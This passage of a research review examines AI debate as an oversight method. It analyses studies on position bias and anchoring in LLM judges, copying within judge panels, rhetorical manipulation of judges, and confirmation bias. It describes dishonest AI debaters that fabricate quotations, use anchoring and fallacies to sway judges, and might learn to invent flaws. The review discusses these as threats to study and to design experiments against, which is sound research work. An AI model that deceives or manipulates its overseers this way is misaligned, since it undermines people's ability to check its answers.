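The drop shows that the final verdicts were less stable, but it doesn't show that the judge was attached to its first verdict. A judge that never revised its verdicts would have kept its original consistency rate of 0.772. The judge seems instead to have changed its verdicts, and to have done so differently in the two runs.

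The figures also don't establish that position bias became stronger. The researchers had encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, and a judge that sometimes changes its verdict in response will be less consistent even if order doesn't affect when it does so. Suppose there are no ties and the critic reverses a random share *q* of verdicts, independently in each run. Two verdicts that matched before will stop matching if the critic reverses exactly one of them, which has probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Reversing 8% of verdicts this way would lower consistency from 0.772 to 0.696, and reversing 21% would lower it to 0.594. An experimenter would need the same-order baseline described earlier to rule this out.

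Ma and colleagues also tested a design in which no judge has to respond to criticism. Several judges give verdicts independently, and a meta-judge either selects one or writes its own after reading them all. Overall, any drop in consistency compared with a single judge was slight, typically less than 2%. With GPT-4o-mini as the meta-judge on a second dataset, position consistency rose from 0.793 to 0.854 when it wrote its own verdict after reading four others. Pools of only two verdicts generally did worse than a single judge.

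Finally, the researchers replaced the critic with one that order cannot affect. They used PINE, a method that changes how a model processes the position of its input, on Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older open model. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency rose to 0.817 after one round and 0.831 after three. Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 0.814 to 0.802, then rose to 0.821.

This fits the idea that the judge tends to follow its critic. If the critic gives the same assessment in both orders, a judge that follows it will become more consistent. However, the PINE critic was also a different model, so an unmodified Qwen1.5 critic would be a better control. Adding PINE to the meta-judge's pool made no clear difference. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own verdict, consistency on MT-Bench was 0.819 with the four original judges and 0.817 with PINE as a fifth. The meta-judge also did not favour PINE's judgements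 when selecting one, so it apparently could not identify the judgement free of position bias.

### Recording the verdict turn by turn

A turn-by-turn record of the judge's probabilities would show when its view formed and how much each speech changed it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* collected such records from human judges, who gave a probability for each answer before the debate and again on every turn. The debaters could see these probabilities, so an honest debater could notice that the judge had been misled and respond, unlike the debater in Irving and Askell's example whose judge had misunderstood the question. A dishonest debater could also see which arguments were working.

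The judge decided when to stop. If *p* is the final probability given to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue, the judge's score was

$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t$$

The logarithm makes reporting honest probabilities the best strategy, and the second term subtracts 0.05 points for each extra round. A judge who is 99.5% sure expects to lose only about 0.045 points by stopping immediately, so it expects no gain from another round that would make up for the penalty. But if such judges are right only 90% of the time, stopping loses them 0.77 points on average, and another round could have gained them much more than the 0.05-point penalty.

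The human judges were overconfident when they reported high confidence. In 33% of their mistakes, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their preferred answer, so the debaters never got to reply to the judge's final reasoning. A provisional verdict can therefore affect the outcome even if the judge reads every speech fairly, because the judge may end the debate before hearing a speech that would have changed its mind. The records can't show whether stating a probability made the judges stick to it, since every judge had to state one.

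There are fewer records of how AI judges' verdicts change during a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges for an answer and a confidence score before the debate and again after all three rounds. This measures the total change but doesn't show which round caused it. Elasky and colleagues had their judge rate each debater's answer as correct or incorrect in its final decision, with a confidence between 0.50 and 1.00. Asking for these ratings after every round would show how the judge's verdict changed during the debate.

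Judges more often give a verdict in every round when they debate each other. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), each model opens its message with its current verdict, and the discussion ends when the models agree or after four rounds. *SLMJury* (2026) shows each of three judges its own previous judgement and those of the other two, then asks it to reflect, criticise and refine. Because each judge sees all three judgements, any of them could prompt it to change its mind, and a judge that keeps its verdict could be anchored to it or could have been right the first time.

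### Is a settled verdict a sound one?

*SLMJury*'s judges stop as soon as all three agree, or take a majority vote after five rounds. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical rule instead. Its panels of seven judges discuss each item for up to ten rounds. After every round, the researchers estimate how the judges' rate of correct verdicts is distributed over a whole dataset. They calculate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions for this round and the previous one. The discussion stops when this statistic stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

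The rule saves a lot of computation with little loss of accuracy. Discussions stopped after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about one percentage point lower than it would have been after the full ten. Further discussion would therefore have changed little, but the verdicts could still be wrong. On JudgeBench, Llama-3.1-8B panels stopped after six rounds with an accuracy of 58.6%, so they had settled on the wrong answer for about 41% of the items.

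The same study shows how this happens. Before discussion, the number of correct judges in a panel varied widely from item to item. After two rounds, most panels had either all seven judges right or all seven wrong. Unanimity in these panels was therefore weak evidence of correctness. The rule tracks correct verdicts, so an overseer who doesn't know the right answers would have to adapt it.

Discussion sometimes helped. With discussion, Gemini-2.0-Flash panels scored 81.8% on LLMBar, a benchmark for judges, compared with 77.8% by simple majority vote. But on BIG-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks, Llama-3.1-8B panels scored 74.0% with discussion, compared with 81.8% by simple vote. Hu and colleagues prove that discussion should beat a vote, but their proof assumes that judges who interpret a task the same way respond independently. They note that this assumption may fail if the models copy each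 other or share strong biases.

AI judges do seem to copy one another. Carro and colleagues had judges read a debate, give a verdict and then discuss it with other judges. The researchers had prompted some of the judges to start from a false belief about the topic. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges whose first verdict was in the minority changed it 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Requiring agreement also lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels where most judges had started from the true belief. The judges' earlier verdicts evidently did not bind them very strongly when their peers disagreed.

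In seven-judge panels of the same model, outvoted judges who started from the true belief gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those who started from the false belief adopted the correct answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with 11.1% giving up the correct answer and 27.8% adopting it. Agreement among copies of one model is therefore a particularly poor reason to stop deliberating.

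Another approach is to stop when the jurors have no new arguments. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the discussion can end when the jurors agree unanimously, start repeating themselves, or go a full round without making a substantive new point. A moderator decides this without seeing the problem or the solution, so its opinion of the answer can't influence when the discussion ends. This also means it can't tell whether the jurors have overlooked something important.

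### A direct test of the judge's own verdict

To find out whether a provisional verdict binds a debate judge, an experimenter could take finished debates and have the judge read each one under four conditions:

| Condition | What the judge sees before its final verdict |
|---|---|
| Final verdict only | The whole transcript |
| Provisional verdict visible | The whole transcript, with the judge's own verdict after round one |
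| Provisional verdict removed | The whole transcript, after the experimenter has recorded and deleted the judge's verdict from round one |
| Random verdict inserted | The whole transcript, with a verdict chosen by coin toss and presented as the judge's own after round one |

The debaters' speeches have to stay the same throughout, so the debaters must not have seen any provisional verdict. If they had, they could have tailored their later speeches to it.

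Comparing the visible and removed conditions shows whether seeing the provisional verdict makes the judge stick to it. Suppose the final verdict matches the provisional one in 80% of debates when the provisional one is visible and 70% when it has been removed. Seeing it accounts for 10 percentage points of the agreement. If seeing it pushed the judge away from it, as happened with White and colleagues' students, the difference would be negative. If the experimenter knows the right answers, comparing accuracy in the two conditions shows whether the extra agreement preserved correct verdicts or mistakes.

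The removed and final-verdict-only conditions serve as a check on each other. If the experimenter deletes both the provisional verdict and the request for it, the judge receives the same text in both conditions, so any difference must be due to chance. Keeping the request but blanking out the answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did with "xx", would show whether the request alone affects the judge.

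The visible condition can't fully separate the influence of a provisional verdict from the influence of the reasons behind it, because judges state verdicts they already lean towards. Random verdicts solve this problem because they don't depend on the judge's view of round one, as in the test of other evaluators' verdicts at the end of the previous section. The effect would probably be largest in close debates, since Gemma usually corrected planted answers that were obviously wrong. Presenting the same verdicts as another model's would show whether it matters that the judge thinks a verdict is its own.

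The experimenter also has to decide whether the provisional verdict includes a rationale. A rationale repeats one side's arguments, so deleting only the verdict would leave much of its influence in place. Inserting a random verdict is also harder with a rationale, because somebody has to write an equally convincing rationale for each side.

The judge needs to read each transcript several times in every condition, or chance could look like an effect. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) similarly asks the same judge five times with its evidence in different orders, then compares every other difference with the resulting variation.

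Nobody appears to have run all four conditions on a judge of debates. Kumaran and colleagues come closest. They compared visible and hidden answers, and also presented planted answers as the model's own. But the planted answers were always wrong, and the models answered short questions and received one-line advice instead of reading a debate. Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side prompt resembles a condition in which the judge gives only a final verdict, but their other condition added a user who disagreed as well as an earlier answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier answer. Ma and colleagues always left the first verdict in view, and Carro and colleagues always asked for an answer before the debate.

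## Do speaking order and rhetoric decide who wins a debate?

A debater can also supply an anchor by picking one point early and getting the judge to measure everything else against it. Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested this technique and three others in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate and found that verdicts shifted towards the side that used the techniques. The participants also seemed to favour the first speaker, though the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The experiment reveals little about AI judges because of how the researchers selected the debates.

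### Sixty-eight debates about four mysteries

The debates concern four short detective stories with known solutions. One side accuses the culprit, and the other accuses the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website suspected most. The sides take turns, with three speeches each. They first lay out facts without accusing anyone, then make their accusations, and finally attack each other's accusation. The judges read the debate but not the story, and earn a $0.50 bonus for choosing the side that accused the culprit.

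Each story has one unmanipulated debate. In the others, one side uses one of the four techniques, and there are two versions of each combination:

$$4\ \text{stories}\times(1+4\ \text{techniques}\times2\ \text{sides}\times2\ \text{versions})=68$$

A language model created each manipulated debate by rewriting one side's accusation and rebuttal. The opponent's speeches stayed the same, so the opponent could not point out that a technical term was empty or an argument circular. The experiment therefore measures how well people resist rhetoric that nobody challenges, which is probably harder than resisting it in a real debate.

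| Technique | What the manipulated side did | Shift towards that side (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Treated one incriminating point as the standard for everything else | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used one of seven kinds of faulty argument, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic-sounding terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
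| Verbosity | Added another reason, with supporting facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the pooled result is clearly above zero. Between 72 and 76 people judged debates with each technique, which is too few to establish an effect for any single technique or to tell which works best.

The pooled figure comes from comparing two groups. When the first speaker used a technique, 66.9% of judges chose the first speaker. When the second speaker used one, 49.7% of judges chose the first speaker. Moving the technique from one side to the other therefore changed the first speaker's share by 17.2 points, and the reported shift is half of that. Liu and colleagues calculate it from a logistic model, in which α is the general lean towards the first speaker and β is the effect of the technique:

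$$\Delta=\tfrac12\left[\sigma(\alpha+\beta)-\sigma(\alpha-\beta)\right]=\tfrac12\,(0.693-0.520)\approx0.086$$

Here σ converts log-odds to a probability, and the fitted values are α = 0.448 and β = 0.366.

The comparison is fair because both sides used every technique in every story, so a story that made one side's case easy affected both groups alike. But the interval is probably too narrow. It was calculated as if the judges were independent, when about five people read each manipulated debate and all the debates came from four stories.

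In the unmanipulated debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used a technique. Compared with this baseline, the techniques raised the second speaker's share of votes by 21 percentage points but didn't raise the first speaker's. Only 72 people judged the unmanipulated debates, so this difference between the speakers could be due to chance. It's also possible that rhetoric mainly helps the side that is behind, but a model with the same effect for both speakers can't show this.

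The verbosity result may not be a bias, because the extra length consisted of another reason and more facts from the story.

### How the anchoring technique worked

In an unmanipulated debate, the accusation first states that the suspect is guilty and then gives the facts. In the anchored version, it first draws attention to one incriminating interpretation of the facts and then states the conclusion. The rebuttal returns to the same interpretation before dismissing the opponent's accusation.

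The instructions told the debater to keep answering the other side's evidence, but to present the question as whether that evidence outweighed the chosen point. Liu and colleagues give the example of a team that missed its first deadline. A speaker concedes that the team's later improvements deserve consideration, insists on weighing them against the missed deadline, and ends by calling the missed deadline the clearest sign of the team's reliability.

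This anchor is a piece of evidence, unlike the prior scores and provisional verdicts in earlier sections, and it may deserve a lot of weight. In one of the stories, *The Diamond Necklace*, high-heel marks in a bedroom carpet point to the real thief, so a judge has good reason to keep returning to them. But repeating the point adds no evidence, so any shift in the judge's view that comes from repetition and framing is bias, even when the point is sound.

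It is uncertain whether speaking order and rhetoric affected the result. The estimate of 9.2 points is compatible with both no effect and a shift of 20 points. Reliably detecting a 9.2-point effect would take roughly three times as many judges.

### Did the first speaker have an advantage?

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In the unmanipulated debates, they were right 75% and 32% of the time, respectively. Liu and colleagues regard these estimates as unconfounded because the side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two.

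However, the order never changed within a story, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories. The accuracy figures below cover the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The last column is based on how website readers voted after reading the full stories. Each suspect's score is their "guilty" votes minus their "innocent" votes, and the column shows the culprit's score minus the innocent suspect's.

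| Story | Whom the first speaker accused | Judges who were right | Culprit's lead among website readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | The culprit | 72% | 1,431 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | The culprit | 66% | 146 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | The innocent suspect | 51% | 1,397 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | The innocent suspect | 29% | 443 |

The results would look the same if the debates about the first two stories made a better case for the truth. There are six ways to choose which two of the four stories have the true side speaking first, so even if order had no effect, a random choice would pick the two easiest stories one time in six. The researchers report a p-value below 0.001, but this treats the 369 judges as independent evidence, when the sample for speaking order is only four stories.

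There are still some reasons to think the effect is real. The website readers' votes suggest that each pair contained one easy story and one harder one, although those readers knew the whole story and the judges didn't. Six AI models judged the four unmanipulated debates and chose the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts. If the first speakers had obviously better cases, the models should have favoured them too, as the people did. A first-speaker advantage would also fit the older psychological studies, most of which found that people who give a single judgement at the end favour what they heard first.

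A swap test would have been easy to add here, because the prompts had each debater answer a fixed summary of the opponent's accusation rather than the accusation itself. The two speeches in each stage would therefore still make sense in reverse order.

### Few judges recognised the techniques

After giving their verdicts, 55% of the judges of manipulated debates said they had noticed biased argument, but so did 49% of the judges of unmanipulated ones. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side. Those who did had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, but their verdicts were no more accurate. Recognising the rhetoric may have made them less likely to be swayed by it. But the question came after the verdict, so people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased.

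Overall, about 52% of the judges were right, which is close to guessing. Khan and colleagues' human judges reached 88% accuracy in debates where they could rely on verified quotations. Rhetoric may have more influence when judges have so little to check, so the 8.6-point shift may not be typical of debate.

Judges who said they had relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Much of this gap came from *The Diamond Necklace*, where the figures were 85% and 25%. In *Our Quarterback Is Missing*, these judges did worse than the others, at 63% against 76%. Relying on physical evidence seems to have helped when the decisive clue was physical, but a judge cannot know in advance whether it will be.

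### Why the experiment does not measure AI judges

Before showing the debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested every manipulated version on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They kept a version only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed away from it. Otherwise, they generated and tested a new one. Because of this selection, every AI verdict that changed moved in the predicted direction.

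This rule would produce apparent effects even from useless techniques. Suppose a technique does nothing, each model changes its verdict at random 10% of the time, and three of the six models already favour the manipulated side. Those three can only move away from it, and the other three can only move towards it. The probability that a version passes is

$$0.9^3\times(1-0.9^3)\approx0.20$$

About one version in five would pass by chance, so the researchers could fill the collection by generating around five candidates for each place.

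The published verdicts show large differences between models. In 32 of the 64 manipulated debates, the technique supported the side GPT-5.4 had originally rejected, and it switched its verdict in 23. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in 4 of its 32. Gemini may be harder to sway, but these counts come from debates that passed the filter, and for each story a single verdict on the unmanipulated debate served as the comparison for 16 manipulated ones. To measure the effect on AI judges, the researchers would have to use the unfiltered versions, or judge the filtered ones with models that had no part in the filtering.

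The human results don't have this problem, because nobody selected debates by how people judged them. But they apply only to rhetoric that had already swayed at least one AI judge. This sample is unusual but relevant to training, because a debater trained against an AI judge would also keep whatever had swayed that judge. The human results show that rhetoric selected this way swayed people as well.

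### Position, length and confidence in AI judges

Khan and colleagues tested the AI judges of their own debates, all of which are now old models, for biases. In a swap test, GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the strongest position bias, while GPT-4-Turbo, like the human judges, showed very little. This is another reason for caution about the first-speaker advantage in the detective debates, since people don't favour one position in every kind of debate.

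To test the effect of length, the researchers asked debaters to write speeches of 100, 200 or 300 words and ran a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Debaters who wrote more had higher ratings, though this experiment has the same weakness as the verbosity test above. When debaters revised their speeches after criticism, they won more often, but their speeches also got longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved. They settled on a target of 100 words and rejected speeches under 70 or over 150.

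The AI judges were also overconfident, whereas human judges tended to be underconfident. When GPT-4-Turbo gave an answer a high probability, it was right less often than that probability implied. Its confidence was generally lower when swapping the order of the answers reversed its verdict, but sometimes it remained more than 98% sure despite the reversal. Discarding low-confidence verdicts would therefore miss some cases of position bias.

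Some judges believed quotations that the quotation tool had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. A false quotation manipulates the judge more directly than jargon does, because it presents made-up evidence. Judge accuracy fell when debaters had to argue without the quotation tool, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily.

### Do more rounds help?

Extra rounds let an honest debater correct false claims, but they also let a dishonest one make more. Khan and colleagues tested debates of different lengths, up to six rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell significantly after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high but didn't improve. The researchers suggest that the side with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive to AI judges as a debate continues. The weaker judge may instead have lost track of the arguments as the text grew longer.

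Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that the number of turns had little effect on accuracy across their nine tasks, and that presenting the answers in both orders also made little difference. Position bias could still decide individual debates. A judge that favours the first answer gains accuracy when the right answer comes first and loses it when the right answer comes second, so its average accuracy can stay the same.

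In Elasky and colleagues' experiments with code and logic puzzles, nearly all of the debate's effect came from the critic's first message. The full debate included a proposed solution, the critic's first message and later rebuttals. A shorter version left out the rebuttals. On the three pairings of models where debate helped, the two versions led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. The judges were about equally good at telling right solutions from wrong ones in both versions.

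### Was the critic's first message an anchor or just the best evidence?

The high agreement between the two versions fits two explanations. The critic's first message may have fixed the judge's opinion, or it may have already contained everything useful. In either case, later speeches wouldn't change many verdicts.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case that supports the second one. A programming task asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to *s*. The proposed program accepted some impossible requests because it didn't enforce the smallest possible total, 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample cases supplied with the task and approved the program. The critic then gave the correct minimum and an example on which the program failed. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced the case *n* = 3 and *s*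 = 3, where the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program. This reason for rejecting it would have been just as good in the final speech.

In another of their cases, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* was 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks, falsely claimed that the program handled *n* = 0 separately, and confidently dismissed the objection. So a critic's first message doesn't automatically anchor the judge. This judge kept to the proposed solution, which it had read before the critic's message. Weak judges may therefore be more at risk of anchoring on the solution than on the critic's reply, though one transcript isn't enough to establish that.

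The judges' written reasoning offers broader support. Elasky and colleagues checked whether judges that reached correct verdicts had done any verification of their own. In debates on the three pairings that benefited from debate, 91% to 100% of correct verdicts included some verification. With gpt-oss-20B, a judge that gained nothing from debate, the rate was 82% in consultancy but only 31% in debate. We would expect judges that use the critic's message as evidence to check the arguments.

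However, the judges that benefited ended up within about 3 points of the critic at classifying solutions, as they would have if they had simply copied it. The critic mostly erred by approving wrong solutions and seldom invented flaws in correct ones, so the judges had few chances to show that they could reject a bad objection.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by putting the critic's decisive counterexample in its first message in half the debates and in its last message in the other half, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. If the judge rejects 80% of the wrong solutions in both groups, the objection's content matters rather than its timing. If the rate drops to 60% when the objection comes last, the judge has given too much weight to what it read earlier. In a harder test, the critic would begin with a false objection that the proposer then refutes. A judge that used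 the critic's message only as evidence would drop the objection, while an anchored judge would tend to keep it.

These results don't show that rebuttals are useless in training. Elasky and colleagues say so too, because their debaters had not been trained to win debates. A critic trained with no opponent to answer it might learn to invent flaws, which would make rebuttals more valuable than they were in these experiments.

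### Should debaters take turns or speak at the same time?

A debate's format affects which claims a debater can answer. If Alice and Bob alternate for six speeches and Alice starts, Bob can reply to all three of her speeches, but she can reply to only two of his. If they write simultaneously for three rounds, each can reply to two of the other's speeches. Khan et al. and Elasky et al. both used simultaneous speeches, which remove Bob's extra reply. This format doesn't remove position bias, because the transcript still has to show one speech before the other.

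Simultaneous speeches slow down the exchange. In Irving and colleagues' example with prime numbers, Bob has to see Alice's count for each half of the range before he can say which half is wrong. If both write at once, he has to wait until the next round to do this. The same argument can therefore take more rounds, which is a disadvantage if the judge gets worse as the debate goes on.

Both formats also allow false claims that the opponent has no chance to refute. Only the last speaker can make one when speeches alternate, but both debaters can in the final round when speeches are simultaneous. The simultaneous format is more even in this respect, but it may mislead the judge more often. Liu and colleagues limited the problem by forbidding new evidence in rebuttals, a rule that works in either format if someone enforces it.

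The detective debates are weak evidence about the effects of alternating speeches, even though the judges read the speeches in turn. The debaters were replying to prepared summaries, so the second speaker went last but couldn't answer the first speaker's rebuttal. If the first-speaker advantage is real, it must come from the order in which the judges read the speeches, rather than being a fair result of who got to reply.

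To compare the formats, an experimenter would use the same questions and debaters in both, with each debater opening half the time for each answer. Suppose the first speaker wins 54% of simultaneous debates and 47% of alternating ones. In simultaneous debates, the first speaker is only the one whose speech appears first, so the 54% reflects the judge's position bias. If that bias is the same in both formats, the extra reply in alternating debates raises the second speaker's win rate by about 7 percentage points. Despite this advantage, alternating debates could still lead to more correct verdicts if the extra reply helps honest debaters, by letting them expose false claims, more than it helps dishonest ones.

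## How do a judge's prior beliefs affect a debate?

A judge may favour one answer before the debate starts. Its prior belief is the probability it gives each answer before reading any argument. This belief can come from training. Carro and colleagues asked AI judges, before any debate, which of two statements was true on 100 points of science and technology, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 85% of the time using only what it had learned in training. A prior belief can also come from the judge's instructions, if they assign it a persona with opinions, or from knowing which answer the supervised model gave. The judge is likely to know this in practice, because people usually want to check an answer that a system has already produced.

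### When does a prior become a bias?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief and discount information against it. Carlson and Russo's jurors did this in favour of the side they were leaning towards. A judge who keeps a belief after hearing good arguments against it does not necessarily have this bias, because a well-founded prior can outweigh those arguments.

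To tell a fair judge from a biased one, an experimenter needs judges with opposed priors to read the same debate. Suppose one judge starts at 80% for A and another at 20%, and the debate favours B by 6 to 1. Fair judges would end at 40% and 4%. They would still disagree, but each judge's odds on A would have fallen by a factor of six. If the first judge's odds fall by a factor of only three, it ends at 57% and has probably discounted the arguments against its belief. Some discounting can be justified by knowledge of the subject, since a well-informed judge is right to doubt a quotation that contradicts established facts.

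A judge can also weigh every argument fairly and still go wrong because it is too sure of its prior.

### People who disagreed about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific papers.

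In debate, two copies of GPT-4o with access to sources argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued for a randomly chosen answer. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and the judges answered both before and after. This table shows how their accuracy changed:

| Judges' general views | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
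| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points among both mainstream and sceptical judges in a study by Rahman and colleagues. They conclude that debate benefited mainstream judges most, because these judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which could be chance. The difference is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy.

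The two groups also started with nearly the same accuracy, so their general views gave them little information about the specific claims. The experiment is therefore a better test of how debate works for people with opposed outlooks than of whether debate can overturn a firm belief about the disputed answer.

These judges changed their minds readily in the consultancy sessions. Judges who started with the wrong answer ended up right 74.7% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, and judges who started with the right answer gave it up 50.7% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Strong confirmation bias would have produced more resistance in both cases. In debate, where another debater defended the judge's first answer, mainstream judges went from right to wrong in only 8.6% of sessions, compared with 22.9% in consultancy.

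Debate corrected 61.5% of judges' wrong first answers when their confidence was below 40%, but only 33.3% when it was above 70%. This could be reasonable, since a well-founded belief should take more evidence to overturn. The published rates imply that the confident judges' first answers were right about 70% of the time, and the least confident judges' about 57%. More confident judges were therefore more accurate, but people who put their confidence at 70% to 100% should have been right more often than that. Overconfidence in their first answers could explain why they were harder to correct, even if they read the debate without bias.

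### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o personas that matched the human judges in age, education, politics and views on COVID-19, among other things. The judges' accuracy after debate was as follows:

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters knew | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters did not know | 77.3% |
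| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| Human judges | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

Debate beat consultancy for every type of judge, by 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

Personas made GPT-4o more accurate, which is surprising because about half of them were sceptical. They did not make it judge debates more like the people they were modelled on. GPT-4o agreed with the corresponding human judge on 67.9% of debated claims without a persona and 66.1% with one. If the two judges' errors were unrelated, their accuracy alone would produce agreement of about 58% without a persona and 61% with one. It is unclear why the personas improved accuracy.

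Carro and colleagues assigned beliefs that were more directly relevant to the disputed answer. For example, a judge might start with the false belief that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, then read a debate about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of every debate. The table shows accuracy before and after debate for three of the judges. The true-belief figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are derived from the reported averages.

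| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief assigned | False belief assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

If a debate favours the truth, a fair judge should move towards the truth whatever its prior belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so under both assigned beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further towards the belief they were given, as confirmation bias would produce.

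Another possible explanation is that judges chose the answer that fitted their assigned belief because they were following the prompt. It told them to answer from their assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have found these instructions contradictory. Each debater also had to argue in line with the general belief behind its answer, so a judge could learn from the debate which answer fitted its assigned belief.

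Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its prior belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when that belief was false. The judge heard only one case from a consultant, whereas a debate always included a case for what the judge already believed.

When they were not assigned a belief, most of these judges had little to gain from debate because they already knew most of the answers, unlike Khan and colleagues' judges, who could not read the story. Debate can even lead a judge to abandon a correct prior belief. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate.

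In Carro and colleagues' experiments, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. But the debate group started about 10 points lower, probably by bad luck, so some of its improvement may be a return to the level expected from guessing. With roughly 100 people in each condition, the 9-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance.

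### When the judge knows the model's answer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with people who knew that an AI system was right most of the time. In the first, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They gave an initial answer, talked to GPT-3.5 and then answered again. When asked directly, the model got three of each person's four questions right. Before the conversation, half the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both answers.

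Participants who saw both arguments ended with 73% accuracy and those who did not ended with 69%, but the two groups' improvement did not differ significantly. The model alone scored 75%, so both groups would have done slightly better by always accepting its answer. In an unplanned analysis of the questions the model got wrong, participants who had read the arguments were significantly more accurate than those who had not.

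The arguments also reduced deference. Participants who had not read them multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about 5 on average, and those who had read them by about 2.9. An answer from a source that is right 75% of the time justifies multiplying the odds by 3. This comparison is rough, because nobody told the participants the exact figure and the conversations gave them other evidence. Overall, the participants who had not read the arguments gave more accurate probabilities, with a Brier score (squared error, where lower is better) of 0.329, compared with 0.376 for those who had. Deference works well when the model is usually right, but it fails on the questions the model gets wrong, which are the ones where an overseer is needed.

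Some participants avoided the model's mistake without having to resist its advice. In 72 cases, a participant got the right answer although the model had got it wrong when asked directly. In 20 of these cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation and did not openly contradict itself later.

The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, on similar subjects. For each one, they gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's written answer, another after reading it and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received questions, suggested by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

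The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%, although that group is too small to support a firm conclusion.

After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a second wave of participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer. In the conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) quote participants who grew more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the AI.

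Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but it is weak evidence if the search would probably have missed one. Suppose a person gives each of 100 wrong answers a 75% chance of being right, and a search exposes 20 of them. If such a search never seems to contradict a right answer, the person's confidence should drop to zero for those 20 and rise to 79% for the other 80, which lowers the average from 75% to 63%. A sound researcher can therefore become more confident in some wrong answers, but their average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall.

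The average rise suggests that participants gave too much weight to whatever seemed to support GPT-4. But GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and the online sources on those may have been misleading, perhaps in the same way as GPT-4's training data. And experts thought that only 39% of the research questions suggested for the 12 wrong answers would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

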